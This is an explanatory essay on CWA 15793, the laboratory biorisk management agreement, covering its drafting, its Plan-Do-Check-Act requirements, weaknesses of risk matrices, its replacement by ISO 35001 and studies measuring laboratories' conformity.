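# CWA 15793, the laboratory biorisk management standard, as a model for AI risk management

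## Laboratory safety before 2008 and how the agreement was written

CWA 15793 is a voluntary agreement on how an organisation that handles dangerous microorganisms or toxins should manage the risks. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN), an association of national standards bodies, first published it in February 2008 as *Laboratory biorisk management standard*. Its requirements cover who in the organisation is responsible for safety, how staff assess a risk before work starts, what happens after an incident, and how managers find out whether these measures work. It does not set building specifications or list controlled organisms. An international standard, ISO 35001, succeeded it in 2019, and people looking for precedents for AI safety standards have since cited the two together.

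CEN's *Laboratory biorisk management* (2011), the second edition of the agreement, defines biorisk as the likelihood of harm from a biological agent or toxin combined with the severity of that harm. The harm may be accidental or intentional. Biosafety covers the containment principles, technologies and practices that prevent unintentional exposure to agents and toxins, or their accidental release. Biosecurity means guarding and accounting for the same materials so that nobody loses, steals, misuses or deliberately releases them. *Biosafety professionals as stakeholders in the BTWC* (Burns, Byers and colleagues, 2011) describes biosafety as protecting people from the agents and biosecurity as protecting the agents from people who would do harm with them. The meaning of "biosecurity" was still unsettled when the agreement came out. Vets had long used the word for keeping disease off farms,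 and *High-Containment Microbiology Laboratories in Europe* (Kallings and Summermatter, 2012) reported little consensus on its meaning even inside laboratories.

### Levels and lists

The first laboratory-acquired infection in the literature dates from 1893, when a researcher accidentally inoculated himself with the tetanus bacterium. A 1949 questionnaire sent to about 5,000 laboratories recorded 1,342 infections and 39 deaths, according to Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026) in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*.

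Safety specialists responded by improving equipment and classifying pathogens by risk. In 1969 the American biosafety pioneer Arnold Wedum proposed four levels of risk, and the US health agencies and the World Health Organization (WHO) came to use four "risk groups". These range from Group 1, agents that do not cause disease in healthy adults, to Group 4, agents likely to cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually no vaccine or treatment.

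A biosafety level (BSL) describes a laboratory and the work in it, while a risk group describes an organism. Each level combines working practices, safety equipment and building features. At BSL-1, people work on an open bench and rely on good technique and handwashing. BSL-2 adds restricted access and a ventilated cabinet for procedures that may splash or create aerosols. A BSL-3 laboratory is separated from other activities by two sets of doors. Its air pressure is lower than the pressure outside, so air leaks inward, and filters clean the exhaust. BSL-4 laboratories also decontaminate everything that leaves, including waste water, and in many of them staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply.

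A group 3 agent does not automatically need a BSL-3 laboratory, though the two sets of numbers are easy to confuse. Garbuglia and colleagues stress that the level should follow from an assessment of the particular procedure. Testing one patient's sample, for example, carries different risks from growing litres of the same bacterium.

This system spread through two manuals, the WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (1983) and *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL, 1984), published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and National Institutes of Health. Both are advisory, but Reed (2012) observed in *Managing biorisks in containment labs* that many countries adopted such guidelines outright or based their own on them.

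The US select agent rules, by contrast, are law, and they work from a list. In 1995 a white supremacist, Larry Wayne Harris, obtained plague bacteria by mail order. Congress reacted in 1996 by ordering the health department to regulate transfers of agents that could severely threaten public health. It passed further acts after the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters, and the Federal Select Agent Program took its current form under them in 2003. *Standards in biosafety & biosecurity* (Hadshar, 2023), which draws partly on anonymous interviews with experts, traces this history and describes the drawbacks of lists. Lists are incomplete, lag behind new threats, and take little account of how much the danger depends on what a laboratory does with an agent. However, an inspector with a list can quickly settle whether a rule applies, which is harder with a requirement to manage risk well.

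The manuals were less open to Hadshar's criticism than the select agent rules. WHO's third edition, in 2004, already emphasized risk assessment, and Reed described all the main guidelines as based on it, so the familiar contrast between old list-based rules and a new risk-based agreement is too simple. The gap before 2008 was a narrower one, in guidance for managers. American officials wrote in *Efforts to Promote Global Biosecurity and Pathogen Security Standards* (2008), a paper for the members of the Biological Weapons Convention, that biosecurity practices depend on the commitment of an institution's management, and that until recently managers had had no guidance on how to put those practices into effect.

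Between 2006 and 2008 an EU-funded consortium sent questionnaires to 319 European laboratories at the two highest containment levels. Only 98 replied, so the proportions in Kallings and Summermatter's summary of the results are rough. Safety standards at level 3 laboratories varied across the EU, although every member state had reported adopting the same directive on protecting workers from biological agents. Fewer than half of the respondents were overseen by a biosafety committee, and institutions often gave biosafety duties to managers whose other functions could conflict with them. Many sites had installed locks and access controls without basing them on a specific risk assessment, and they paid less attention to threats from insiders. Most of these are organisational failings that a higher containment level would not have fixed.

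### Management systems and certification

Other industries already used management-system standards to address organisational failings. The best known is ISO 9001, on quality, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A bolt maker that follows it has to establish what its customers need, write down how it will meet that need, train its staff accordingly, keep records, check the results and remove the causes of any failure. The standard does not specify how strong the bolts must be. ISO 14001 applies the same approach to environmental harm. OHSAS 18001, which ISO 45001 has since replaced, applied it to workers' health and safety.

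These standards share a cycle, Plan-Do-Check-Act. In CEN's version for laboratories, planning means identifying hazards and setting goals, doing covers training and daily operations, and checking includes monitoring and correcting what has gone wrong. In the last step, managers review the system itself and change it where it falls short. The cycle then repeats, and because continual improvement is one of the requirements, an organisation never finishes complying.

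The agreement was written to fit ISO 9001, ISO 14001 and OHSAS 18001, so that a company already using one of those systems could extend it to biorisk instead of building a second one. Of the 49 terms it defines, 15 are taken word for word or adapted from OHSAS 18001, including "audit" and "nonconformity" (the failure to fulfil a requirement). "Biosafety" and "biosecurity" come from WHO's *Biorisk management* (2006), a guidance document on laboratory biosecurity. WHO had already made the facility and its director responsible for demonstrating that suitable procedures to reduce biorisk were in place, and had recommended a biorisk management committee. The agreement's statement of scope closely follows the first of these ideas. What was new was making them part of an auditable management system.

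That approach lets one document apply to both a university department and a vaccine factory. It also leaves each organisation to assess its own risks and decide whether they are acceptable, so two laboratories could both conform while accepting different risks.

Outsiders therefore want some assurance that the system exists in practice. A laboratory can audit itself and declare that it conforms, or a customer or funder can send its own auditors. The most demanding option is certification, in which an independent body, usually a firm that the organisation pays, examines documents, interviews staff and records nonconformities for the organisation to correct. If the auditors are satisfied, they issue a certificate and return at intervals to check that it is still deserved. National accreditation bodies assess the competence of the certifiers. Standards bodies such as ISO and CEN write the requirements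 but do not issue certificates. The United States said in 2008 that CEN did not propose to certify anybody under the agreement, and that each country adopting it would have to choose its own method and certifiers.

A certificate of this kind confirms that a management system conforms to a standard. It does not measure how often pathogens escape. In high-containment laboratories, "certification" also refers to checks on the physical facility, such as airflow, filters and alarms. A laboratory may hold one kind of certificate without the other.

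### Who proposed the agreement, and why

*The Laboratory Biorisk Management Standard* (McAdam, 2009) presents CWA 15793 as a joint initiative of the European and American biosafety associations and McAdam's employer, Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a Norwegian foundation that works on safety in hazardous industries. DNV had been trying to build ties with the biosafety field for some years. In 2004 it sponsored a lunchtime workshop at the European association's conference in Prague on what biosafety could learn from other industries with major hazards (EBSA, 2004). DNV earns money by certifying management systems, so it had a commercial interest in a document against which laboratories could seek certification. That interest does not make the idea a bad one, but it is relevant because the agreement's authors chose themselves.

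It is less clear who paid for the drafting. CEN's rules make the members of a workshop responsible for its funding, and CEN names no funder in the agreement. In the article by Burns and colleagues, the president of the American association writes that the association "sponsored workshops" on the standard, which may or may not mean the drafting meetings. The US government paid to develop WHO's biosecurity guidance, but in its 2008 account of the CEN workshop it does not claim to have funded the workshop too.

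SARS was a likely trigger for the agreement. In 2003 and 2004, after the epidemic had ended, the virus infected people in laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. Garbuglia and colleagues count six escapes, four of them from a single BSL-3 laboratory in China. The Singapore case involved a sample of West Nile virus contaminated with the SARS virus. The faults there included defective equipment, but also poorly trained staff and bad record-keeping, which a management system is meant to address.

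Neither CEN nor McAdam names SARS, or any other accident, as the reason for the agreement. McAdam's reasons were that the many existing reference documents tended to be technical, prescriptive and national or regional in scope, that other hazardous industries already used management systems, and that laboratories needed to assure the international community that they were managing risk effectively. Hadshar looked for laboratory accidents that had directly caused particular biosafety standards and found no evidence of any.

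There is better evidence that the SARS infections influenced the agreement indirectly. The overview of WHO's *Biorisk management* describes how they raised demand for biosafety guidance, leading to a World Health Assembly resolution in 2005. WHO's guidance followed in 2006, and CEN lists it and the 2004 edition of the WHO manual as the agreement's two central references. But the United States had begun funding that guidance in 2004 to support the Biological Weapons Convention, and in the *Overview of Major International Biosecurity Activities Since the 2003 Intersessional Meeting* (2008) American officials credited bioterrorist attacks with forcing politicians to notice laboratory safety and security. Fear of terrorism probably did as much as SARS to create an audience for the agreement.

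### CEN Workshop 31

CEN Workshop 31, "Laboratory biosafety and biosecurity", drafted the agreement quickly. It met three times in 2007, with the Dutch standards institute NEN as its secretariat, and the text came out the following February. CEN and *Development of a tool to perform systematic gap analysis of Biosafety program* (Rengarajan, 2010) both report 76 participants from 24 countries, while McAdam reports 72 from 24 countries. Participants included WHO, the European Commission, the Asia-Pacific biosafety association, universities, regulators and funding agencies. Another 33 stakeholders commented during a public comment phase. McAdam also mentions consultation with more than 2,000 organisations and individuals, but doesn't explain what it involved.

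McAdam described the participants as coming from all continents. CEN's list does include countries from every inhabited continent, but more than half of the 24 are European, Ghana is the only African country, and Argentina is the only one from Latin America. In the published text, CEN does not break down the 76 participants by country or employer, so readers cannot tell from the agreement how much weight laboratories had compared with consultants and officials.

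Such a workshop produces a CEN Workshop Agreement, or CWA. Anyone with an interest may join, from anywhere in the world, and the participants make all the decisions, from setting the direction to approving the final text by consensus. A full European Standard has to pass a vote of CEN's national members, who must then adopt it at home and withdraw any conflicting national standard. None of that applies to a CWA, which has no regulatory force and is voluntary to follow. The national members endorsed the workshop's process, but CEN states that neither they nor its management centre can be held accountable for the technical content or for conflicts with standards or legislation. According to its cover, the document can "in no way be held as being an official standard".

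This light procedure seems to have been the attraction. A biorisk expert who took part told Hadshar that the document first passed in Europe because the process there was easier. This is one person's anonymous recollection some fifteen years later, but it fits the timetable, since an ISO standard commonly takes about three years and needs the approval of national bodies around the world. CEN is not an EU institution, and a CWA is not a standard in CEN's sense, so Hadshar is wrong to call the result "an EU standard". The confusion is understandable, because the 2008 edition was described as a standard throughout its text. CEN's national members objected, and the 2011 edition replaced the word with "CWA" or "agreement" wherever appropriate.

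## What the agreement requires of a laboratory

The requirements are in clause 4, which follows the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle from policy and planning (4.2 and 4.3) through operation (4.4) to checking (4.5) and review (4.6). Each requirement is in a box and uses "shall". Most boxes have notes below them, which use "should" for recommendations. CEN expects organisations to consider every recommendation but states that nothing in the notes is a requirement. An auditor can therefore record a nonconformity if a laboratory fails to meet a boxed requirement, but not if it only fails to follow a recommendation in the notes.

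The boxed requirements tend to be general, and several of the most concrete measures, such as the hierarchy of controls and the annual review, appear only as recommendations in the notes. A laboratory can also leave out a requirement that does not fit its work, if it explains why. But it cannot claim conformity if the omission affects its ability or responsibility to control biorisk.

### Plan

Top management must write and sign a biorisk policy (4.2.1). It commits them to protecting staff, visitors, the community and the environment, to obeying the law and to continual improvement. They must also commit to putting biorisk management ahead of deadlines, budget targets and all other operational requirements except health and safety. An auditor can check that the signed policy exists, but the clause provides no test of whether managers follow it when an experiment is running late.

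The box requires only that the organisation define a "proactive rather than reactive" approach to the timing of risk assessments (4.3.1.2). A note lists the events that should trigger a new or revised assessment, including new work, new organisms, larger volumes, building changes, unplanned staffing arrangements, unexpected events and new legislation. A laboratory with a shorter list could still conform. Another clause partly compensates for this by making the scientific manager, who runs the research, responsible for ensuring that assessments have been carried out and approved and that the controls are in place (4.4.1.5).

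A diagram in the notes shows the assessment as a loop. Staff describe the planned work, identify the hazards and estimate the risks. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, however improbable, so the list may include pipetting or a fire as well as the organism. Somebody then decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are, the work goes ahead and staff monitor the controls. If not, staff plan further controls, check that the plan is adequate and carry it out, or they revise the project or close it. The laboratory does not have to follow this diagram, but it must decide whether the risks are acceptable, because the agreement includes that decision in its definition of a biorisk assessment (3.6).

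The agreement recommends a hierarchy for choosing controls (4.3.1.5, note). The first options are to eliminate the work, substitute a safer organism or activity, or isolate the hazard, in that order. Engineering controls, such as ventilated cabinets, come next, followed by administrative controls, which CDC's *Semi Quantitative Risk Characterization Tool user guide* (2026) describes as covering policies, oversight and training. Personal protective equipment is last because gloves and masks leave the hazard in place. WHO's *Risk assessment* (2020), a companion to the fourth edition of its laboratory manual, gives examples of the early steps. A diagnostic laboratory can often detect a pathogen's genetic material directly instead of growing the organism, or use a weakened strain to check that a test works.

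The binding part of the same clause requires the laboratory to have a method for assigning each action to a responsible person, with a timetable and a route for reporting and approval. The laboratory must also set documented objectives and targets (4.3.3.1) and monitor whether its controls work (4.3.3.2).

### Do

Top management, which includes the chief executive and directors, has ultimate responsibility for the system (4.4.1.1). A senior manager oversees it, provides resources and reports on how well it performs (4.4.1.2). According to the notes, this manager should be able to allocate resources independently of the need to carry out the research. Scientists who run experiments remain responsible for managing the risks of their own work.

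A biorisk management committee reviews biorisk issues independently (4.4.1.3). It must have written terms of reference, a suitable range of expertise and a senior chair, and it must follow up the actions it assigns. Its role in approving new work appears only in the notes. The agreement also lists the scientific manager as a possible member, so a committee meant to be independent may include people with a stake in the research.

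The biorisk management adviser, whom many institutions call a biosafety officer, has more protection in the binding text. The adviser must be competent, report directly to the responsible senior manager and have delegated authority to stop work (4.4.1.4). The adviser must also be independent of those carrying out the research programme, since an adviser who ran the experiments might have to stop their own work.

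The clause does not specify who can restart the work, whether the senior manager may overrule the adviser, or what happens to an adviser who stops an expensive project. The adviser's authority is delegated by the organisation whose work it may interrupt. The notes allow one person to hold several roles in small organisations, but a note cannot override the requirement of independence. The note to 4.4.4.7 also recommends giving workers generally the authority to stop unsafe work and protecting those who report problems, but only the adviser's authority is binding.

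Most of clause 4.4 covers the day-to-day running of the laboratory. New staff work under close supervision until they have demonstrated competence (4.4.2.2), and according to the notes, no one is exempt because of rank or experience. Managers must plan for absences and departures (4.4.2.3) so that safety does not depend on what one person knows. The laboratory must keep an up-to-date inventory of its agents and toxins and record transfers (4.4.4.2). It must also review the inventory at intervals and keep quantities to a minimum (4.5.3). How detailed the inventory must be depends on the risk, and for some agents a location and the name of the person responsible may be enough.

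The agreement requires a documented process for changes to the design, operation or maintenance of the facility (4.4.4.4). The notes recommend that somebody approve each change before it takes effect and work out how it affects the existing risk assessment. Their examples include small changes that a laboratory might overlook, such as the arrival of a visiting student or a different way of disinfecting waste.

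The security clauses cover people and information as well as locks. A personnel reliability policy controls who may enter or work in the facility (4.4.4.7.1). Depending on the risk, the laboratory may check only employment references or also, where lawful, criminal records, finances and membership of organisations hostile to biological research. CWA 15793 notes that information can be as dangerous as the organisms in storage, and it requires the laboratory to identify sensitive information and control access to it through review and approval (4.4.4.8.5).

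The laboratory must identify all credible and foreseeable emergency scenarios (4.4.5.1), then communicate and test its emergency plans (4.4.5.2). It must hold realistic exercises, including security drills, at regular intervals based on risk (4.4.5.3). The scenarios in the notes include an infected family member, an unexpectedly virulent organism, and intense media attention.

### Check and Act

The laboratory needs documented procedures to record, analyse and learn from accidents and incidents (4.5.4.1). An incident is any event that could cause harm, and an accident is an incident that did (3.30). The binding requirement therefore includes near misses, although the box does not use the term. The notes add trend analysis, feedback to staff and a search for root causes by trained investigators. This clause does not require the laboratory to report incidents to outsiders, although national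 law may. A separate clause requires it to communicate relevant biorisk information to "other relevant parties" (4.4.3) but does not specify who they are.

Corrective action removes the cause of a nonconformity that has already occurred (4.5.4.3), and preventive action removes the cause of a potential one (4.5.4.4). If an audit finds that a technician has missed refresher training, sending the technician on a course fixes only that case. Corrective action would mean repairing whatever let the training lapse, perhaps a reminder system that leaves out part-time staff. Preventive action would include checking whether vaccination reminders have the same fault before anyone misses a dose.

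A laboratory must hold audits and inspections at planned intervals (4.5.5). Auditors check whether the system conforms to the agreement and to the laboratory's own plans, and whether staff carry it out effectively. Managers of the audited area must correct faults without undue delay, and follow-up must include verifying the correction. A note recommends that auditors be independent of the activity, but independence is also part of the definition of "audit" (3.2), so a laboratory can hardly treat it as optional. The auditor can be a colleague who has no responsibility for the audited work.

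Finally, top management reviews the whole system at planned intervals and considers what to change (4.6.1). The notes recommend doing this at least once a year, using audit results, incident investigations and unresolved matters from the previous review. Because the yearly interval is only a recommendation, a laboratory that planned a review every three years would not automatically breach the requirement.

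### No levels and no fixed limit

CEN describes the agreement as performance-based. The organisation chooses its own procedures for reducing risk but has to demonstrate that they are appropriate and validated. For disinfection, CWA 15793 requires appropriate methods (4.4.4.5.2) but does not prescribe a disinfectant or a contact time. The notes recommend having data to show that the method inactivates the laboratory's own organisms under its own conditions.

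This makes the agreement adaptable, but a manager told that a method must be "suitable" still has to find out which methods are. CEN published a separate implementation guide in 2012. ISO's *Implementation guidance for biorisk management for laboratories and other related organizations* (2025), a draft guide to the successor standard, builds on that guide and is 138 pages long, compared with 46 for the agreement.

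The agreement also does not use risk groups or biosafety levels, although laboratories may use both alongside it. The risk depends on the procedure as well as the organism. For an airborne organism that infects people at low doses, WHO rates preparing heat-fixed slides from patients' sputum as a low risk. It rates centrifuging small liquid cultures as a medium risk, because the organism is more concentrated and the centrifuge may create an aerosol.

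Official guidance has since moved further in this direction. *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* (Cena-Diez, 2026) compared ten documents, mostly from European, American and international bodies, and found that all reject, at least implicitly, an automatic link between risk group and biosafety level. Cena-Diez dates WHO's break with that link to the 2020 edition of its manual, twelve years after the agreement. However, judging each procedure separately makes it harder to ensure that different assessors reach the same answer. Cena-Diez proposes an eight-step method to make their answers more consistent, but has yet to test how well assessors at different institutions agree using it.

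The agreement sets no threshold for acceptable risk and only recommends, in a note, that organisations define their own (4.3.1.4). WHO also leaves the decision to the institution and its leaders, and expects it to depend on factors such as local regulations, resources and the value of the work. A good argument for this flexibility is that a hospital that needs to diagnose patients during an outbreak has reason to accept risks that a teaching laboratory does not. But it also means that people who benefit from the research decide how much risk to accept on behalf of neighbours who could be harmed by an escape. When controls do not reduce the risk enough, one option in WHO's longer assessment template is to "consider adjusting the acceptable risk".

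### An invented example

A hypothetical laboratory studies a bacterium that causes a serious but treatable lung infection, and has so far handled it only in sealed tubes. A researcher wants to spray the bacterium into a test box to measure how long it survives in air. This is new work, so the team carries out a risk assessment.

The team uses the two five-step scales from WHO's guide. It rates likelihood as rare, unlikely, possible, likely or almost certain, and consequences as negligible, minor, moderate, major or severe. WHO combines the two ratings in a table that gives the risk in words, from "very low" to "very high". The invented laboratory instead numbers the steps on each scale from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two numbers. It accepts scores up to 5, requires further controls for scores from 6 to 12, and does not allow work that scores higher.

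| Stage | Likelihood | Consequence | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test box on an open bench | 4 (likely) | 4 (major) | 16 | Do not proceed |
| Sealed chamber inside a ventilated cabinet | 2 (unlikely) | 4 (major) | 8 | Add controls |
| Same equipment, weakened strain | 2 (unlikely) | 2 (minor) | 4 | Proceed and monitor |

The chamber and cabinet make exposure less likely, but the bacterium is as dangerous as before, so the consequence stays at 4. The committee then asks whether a weakened strain would answer the research question. It would, and an infection with that strain would clear up by itself. Under the hierarchy of controls, the team should have considered this substitution before it bought the chamber.

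A team determined to keep the original strain could have reached the same score by deciding that the chamber made exposure "rare" instead of "unlikely", which gives 1 × 4 = 4. WHO defines rare as "almost impossible to occur" and unlikely as "not very possible to occur". A reviewer who disagreed would have trouble using those definitions to prove the team wrong.

### What the matrix can hide

In the invented laboratory, a rare catastrophe scores 1 × 5 = 5 and a trivial incident that happens almost daily scores 5 × 1 = 5, so both are acceptable without further controls. Real matrices also give such different incidents the same score. *Review of current incidents and risk calculations* reproduces a matrix from an incident monitoring system of the Royal College of Australasian Pathologists. In that matrix, an error that happens less than once a year but kills a patient scores 5, and so does a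 daily inconvenience. The system then multiplies this score by a rating for detectability, so the two results differ only if one incident is easier for staff to detect than the other.

Rating risks in words instead of numbers can also give very different risks the same rating. In the three-by-three table in WHO's *Risk Assessment Templates* (2020), an unlikely event with severe consequences and a likely event with negligible consequences are both "medium" risks. However, WHO gives medium as an example of an unacceptable risk, so a laboratory that followed its example would add controls in both cases.

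A rare, severe risk and a common, mild one can correctly receive equal scores. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, examined twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. HIV affected about one blood donor in a million and hepatitis G about one in a hundred. They rated HIV as 10,000 times more severe, and multiplying frequency by severity gave both infections a risk of 0.1. That result depends on a debatable severity figure, but the figure is explicit, so readers can dispute it. On a scale from 1 to 5, a severe outcome counts only five times as much as a negligible one. If a catastrophe is a million times worse than a minor incident, and the minor incident happens a thousand times more often, the catastrophe carries a thousand times the expected harm, yet the two can have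 the same score.

Sorting risks into categories also loses information. Vatanpour and colleagues found a thousandfold range of calculated risks within the single category "low". They also tested a more serious objection, that a matrix can rank a larger risk below a smaller one when severe events are rare and mild ones common. This error did not occur with the real infections and appeared only after they added data points generated from a curve fitted to the real data. They advise using a matrix to inform a decision, but not to determine it.

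For dangerous pathogens, the top of the scale may matter more than the tied scores. WHO's highest level for consequences begins at a potential fatality, so the death of one researcher and a pandemic would both score 5.

The ratings can also be wrong before anyone multiplies them. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Biosafety status analysis and risk assessment of laboratories from 2021 to 2023*, applied a five-by-five matrix to 1,001 problems that inspectors had found in 437 laboratories in Jiaxing, China. They rated every problem's severity at 1 or 2, because none had led to an escape, an infection or significant damage. For likelihood, they used each kind of problem's share of the total. Every problem came out as a low or medium risk, and they concluded that the region's overall risk was acceptable. But a fault that has not yet caused an escape may still cause one. And if inspectors had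 found twice as many problems of every kind, the shares would not have changed, so the scores would have been the same.

The agreement's binding text requires only "suitable methodologies" (4.3.1.4), and the notes offer a matrix as one possibility among several, so none of this makes the binding text wrong. A laboratory could send any activity with a top-category consequence to its committee, whatever the likelihood, but the agreement does not require this. The emergency clause provides a partial safeguard, because under it a credible catastrophe belongs among the laboratory's emergency scenarios even if it scores low on the matrix.

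## Adoption, replacement by ISO 35001 and evidence of effect, 2008 to 2026

Laboratories that wanted to follow the agreement soon asked for help interpreting it. According to Rengarajan, the requests came from every major region, and 55 participants from 19 countries met to write guidance. CEN published the guidance as CWA 16393 in 2012. A companion agreement, CWA 16335, deals with the competence of biosafety professionals.

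CEN renewed the agreement itself in September 2011. It made no technical changes. Spain's standards body adopted the renewed text unchanged in 2013.

### A German objection

Roller (2010) opposed the guide in *Comments on WS 55*, a reply to CEN's invitation on behalf of VBIO, a German association of life scientists. He wanted CEN to drop the agreement and start again with everyone it affected. He argued that organisms in the lowest risk group carry no risk by definition, so any new text should build on the existing risk groups and containment levels. He expected more standardisation to bring bureaucracy "with hardly any security advancement". He thought that university laboratories needed an active safety culture more than a certificate, and that neither public nor private institutions could afford to certify laboratories with little or no risk.

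Certification under the agreement is optional, but Roller thought it seemed mandatory for all laboratories, so part of this objection rests on a misreading. The agreement also lets laboratories match their inventories and staff checks to the risk, and lets small organisations combine roles. ISO's *Biorisk management for laboratories and other related organisations* (2019), the text of ISO 35001, likewise calls for a system "appropriate to the nature and scale of any organization".

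The worry about cost is harder to dismiss. Even a small laboratory that wants to conform needs a signed policy, a committee, audits and management reviews. Voluntary documents can also become conditions for funding. In 2010, Roller mentioned that the European Commission was already discussing linking EU funding to checks on scientists' security awareness. *Measures to strengthen international biosafety and biosecurity practices* (Decroly, Berche and colleagues, 2026) proposed that funders of pathogen research require predefined arrangements for managing biorisk.

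### The case for management systems

Ren Salerno and Jennifer Gaudioso argued the opposite in *Laboratory Biorisk Management* (2015), a book they edited as senior managers at Sandia, a US national laboratory. Sandia's *‘Laboratory Biorisk Management’ details safety, security methods for biosciences sites* summarises their case. Salerno said that people had come to apply risk groups and biosafety levels perfunctorily, and that institutions commonly shared risk assessments instead of writing their own. A borrowed assessment leaves out the borrowing institution's own building, procedures and staff training. He cited the previous year's laboratory accidents as evidence that "the current system is broken".

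Their alternative puts more weight on measuring performance. Before an experiment starts, the laboratory decides which signs would show that the work is going safely, then monitors them. For instance, it might track how often staff skip a decontamination step, so that it could correct the practice before anyone fell ill. A laboratory that counts only infections learns of a weakness after someone has been infected. Gaudioso added that the burden should be proportionate to the risk, which is close to what Roller had wanted.

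The accidents are weaker evidence than Salerno suggested. They show that laboratories using biosafety levels sometimes fail, but not that a management system would have prevented the failures. In the book's final chapter, the Sandia researcher Ben Brodsky and a co-author acknowledge that more evidence is needed to show whether biorisk management works. Salerno also warned that an institution could add so many arbitrary requirements that the approach became "yet another administrative checklist".

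By then the approach had spread through training. WHO took up the framework soon after 2008 and asked Sandia and other advisers to create a two-week course for trainers. Sandia also maintained a curriculum of 47 courses, which 500 trainers taught around the world. Salerno later moved to CDC and, according to CDC's *ISO 35001 Standard Published*, became the lead author of ISO 35001. A notice from the Estonian standards body EVS, *Improving biosecurity with first international standard for biorisk management*, names Patty Olinger as convenor of the working group. Olinger had also introduced Rengarajan to biorisk management and sat on her thesis committee. Several people who promoted and taught the approach also wrote the standard. This overlap is common in a small field, but it makes independent tests of the standard's effect more valuable.

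### ISO 35001

ISO's first attempt at a standard was *Laboratory biorisk management system*, a working draft whose scope matched the agreement's almost word for word. ISO deleted the project in May 2016, and its catalogue gives no reason. ISO 35001 followed from the same technical committee in November 2019, and the catalogue describes it, too, as adopted from the 2011 agreement.

The most visible change is the structure. CEN had put all the requirements into one long clause, while ISO spread them over seven: context of the organisation, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. Other ISO management-system standards, such as ISO 45001 on health and safety at work, use the same order, which makes it easier to run several systems together. ISO kept the agreement's main roles, including the committee, the adviser and the scientific manager. Preventive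 action no longer has its own clause, and the planning clause now covers "actions to address risks and opportunities".

ISO 35001 also has a clause on understanding the needs and expectations of interested parties. ISO's definition of these parties includes anyone who believes that the organisation's decisions affect them, so people living near a laboratory qualify. The clause does not give them a vote on how much risk the laboratory may accept.

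ISO 35001 adds organisations that transport hazardous biological materials to the scope of CWA 15793, which already named those that work with, store or dispose of them. It narrows the scope by excluding laboratories that test food or animal feed for microorganisms and toxins, as well as the risks of growing genetically modified crops. It also drops the statement in CWA 15793 that organisations could use the document to seek certification, although certifiers do audit against ISO 35001.

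CEN withdrew the agreement on 13 September 2023, almost four years after its successor appeared. In 2024 ISO amended all its management-system standards, including ISO 35001, to require organisations to consider whether climate change is relevant to their system. The same year it published ISO/TS 5441, on the competence of biorisk management advisers, which has a similar scope to CWA 16335.

Guidance on meeting the requirements took longer. CEN's guide had expired, and ISO described a replacement as "seriously needed" because management based on risk assessment was still fairly new to laboratories. ISO published the final version, ISO/TS 7446, in January 2026, more than six years after the standard it explains. ISO states that the guide adds no requirements. Much of it covers practical tasks such as choosing gloves, commissioning a building and investigating an incident. One annex describes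 enhanced controls for work with especially high biorisk.

ISO has listed ISO 35001 as a "standard to be revised" since 28 November 2025. In April 2026 the revision was still an approved work item, a stage that comes before the first working draft. The 2019 edition, with its 2024 amendment, therefore remains current.

### Who uses it

No one appears to have published a count of laboratories certified to CWA 15793 or ISO 35001. Hadshar also found the extent of adoption unclear. Decroly and colleagues, who include biosafety specialists from several continents, write that "relatively few institutions" have implemented either ISO 35001 or ISO/TS 5441.

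No government appears to require certification either. American officials promote the standard but do not impose it. CDC (2024) describes ISO standards as voluntary and reports a pilot project on ISO 35001 with the Association of Public Health Laboratories. ISO normally sells its standards, but laboratories can obtain this one through CDC, under an arrangement described in the agency's *Access to ISO 35001:2019 Biorisk Management for Laboratories and Other Related Organisations* (2024). *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (2026) recommends that all high-risk laboratories adopt systems aligned with ISO 35001, with national funding and regular outside audits.

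National rules still matter more. *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, compared the national documents of ten G20 members with American ones. It took its ten main points of comparison from the BMBL manual and, for high-risk work, added the select agent rules and US policies on dual-use research. The comparison did not include ISO 35001. The documents of four members, including the United Kingdom, had nothing comparable to the American provisions on inventories of biological materials. ISO 35001 has a clause on such inventories, so a laboratory in one of those countries could gain something from the standard. But GAO did not examine what laboratories do in practice, which can differ from national guidance. For example, Japan's documents matched none of the ten points, but some Japanese universities have their own biosafety manuals.

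### Measuring conformity

Most of the published evidence on adoption comes from gap analyses, in which an assessor compares a laboratory's arrangements with the requirements and lists what is missing. Rengarajan built an early tool for this at Emory University in 2010 by turning CWA 15793 into 391 questions, of which 245 concerned implementation and operation, 71 checking and corrective action, and only 12 management review. She had not yet tested the tool, and she planned to add a scale from 0 to 5 to help managers decide which gaps to close first.

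Two Indonesian studies used a checklist of 202 items from ISO 35001. *Implementation of Bio-Risk Management System in a National Clinical and Medical Referral* (Lestari, Kadir and colleagues, 2021) assessed the national referral centre of a large private chain of clinical laboratories. An item scored 1 if the assessors found it both documented and in use, 0.5 if it was in use but not fully documented, and 0 if it was neither. The centre's eight laboratories averaged 84%. The centre already held certificates for quality management and for health and safety, so it had much of the necessary management system in place.

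In *Analysis of Bio-Risk Management System Implementation in Indonesian Higher Education Laboratory*, Bowolaksono, Lestari and colleagues (2021) applied the same checklist to 11 laboratories at a university. Two scored 55% and 58%, and the other nine scored between 33% and 44%.

In the third study, *Implementation of a Biorisk Management System in Armenia for ISO 35001:2019 Certification*, Danelyan and Tumanyan (2025) describe how their own veterinary laboratory, which tests animals for dangerous diseases, obtained a certificate. A consultant first checked the laboratory against 54 items, of which it met 6 in full, 35 in part and 13 not at all. It had modern containment equipment and fingerprint locks, but had never carried out a biorisk assessment.

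| Clause of ISO 35001 | Indonesian clinical centre, average score | Indonesian university, scores by laboratory | Armenian laboratory, items fully met at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 64% | 14% or 71% | 0 of 4 |
| Leadership | 75% | 16–28% | 1 of 8 |
| Planning | 91% | 0–55% | 0 of 6 |
| Support | 83% | mostly above 50% | 3 of 16 |
| Operation | 93% | all above 50% | 2 of 14 |
| Performance evaluation | 87% | 9–15% | 0 of 3 |
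| Improvement | 92% | 5 of 11 above 50% | 0 of 3 |

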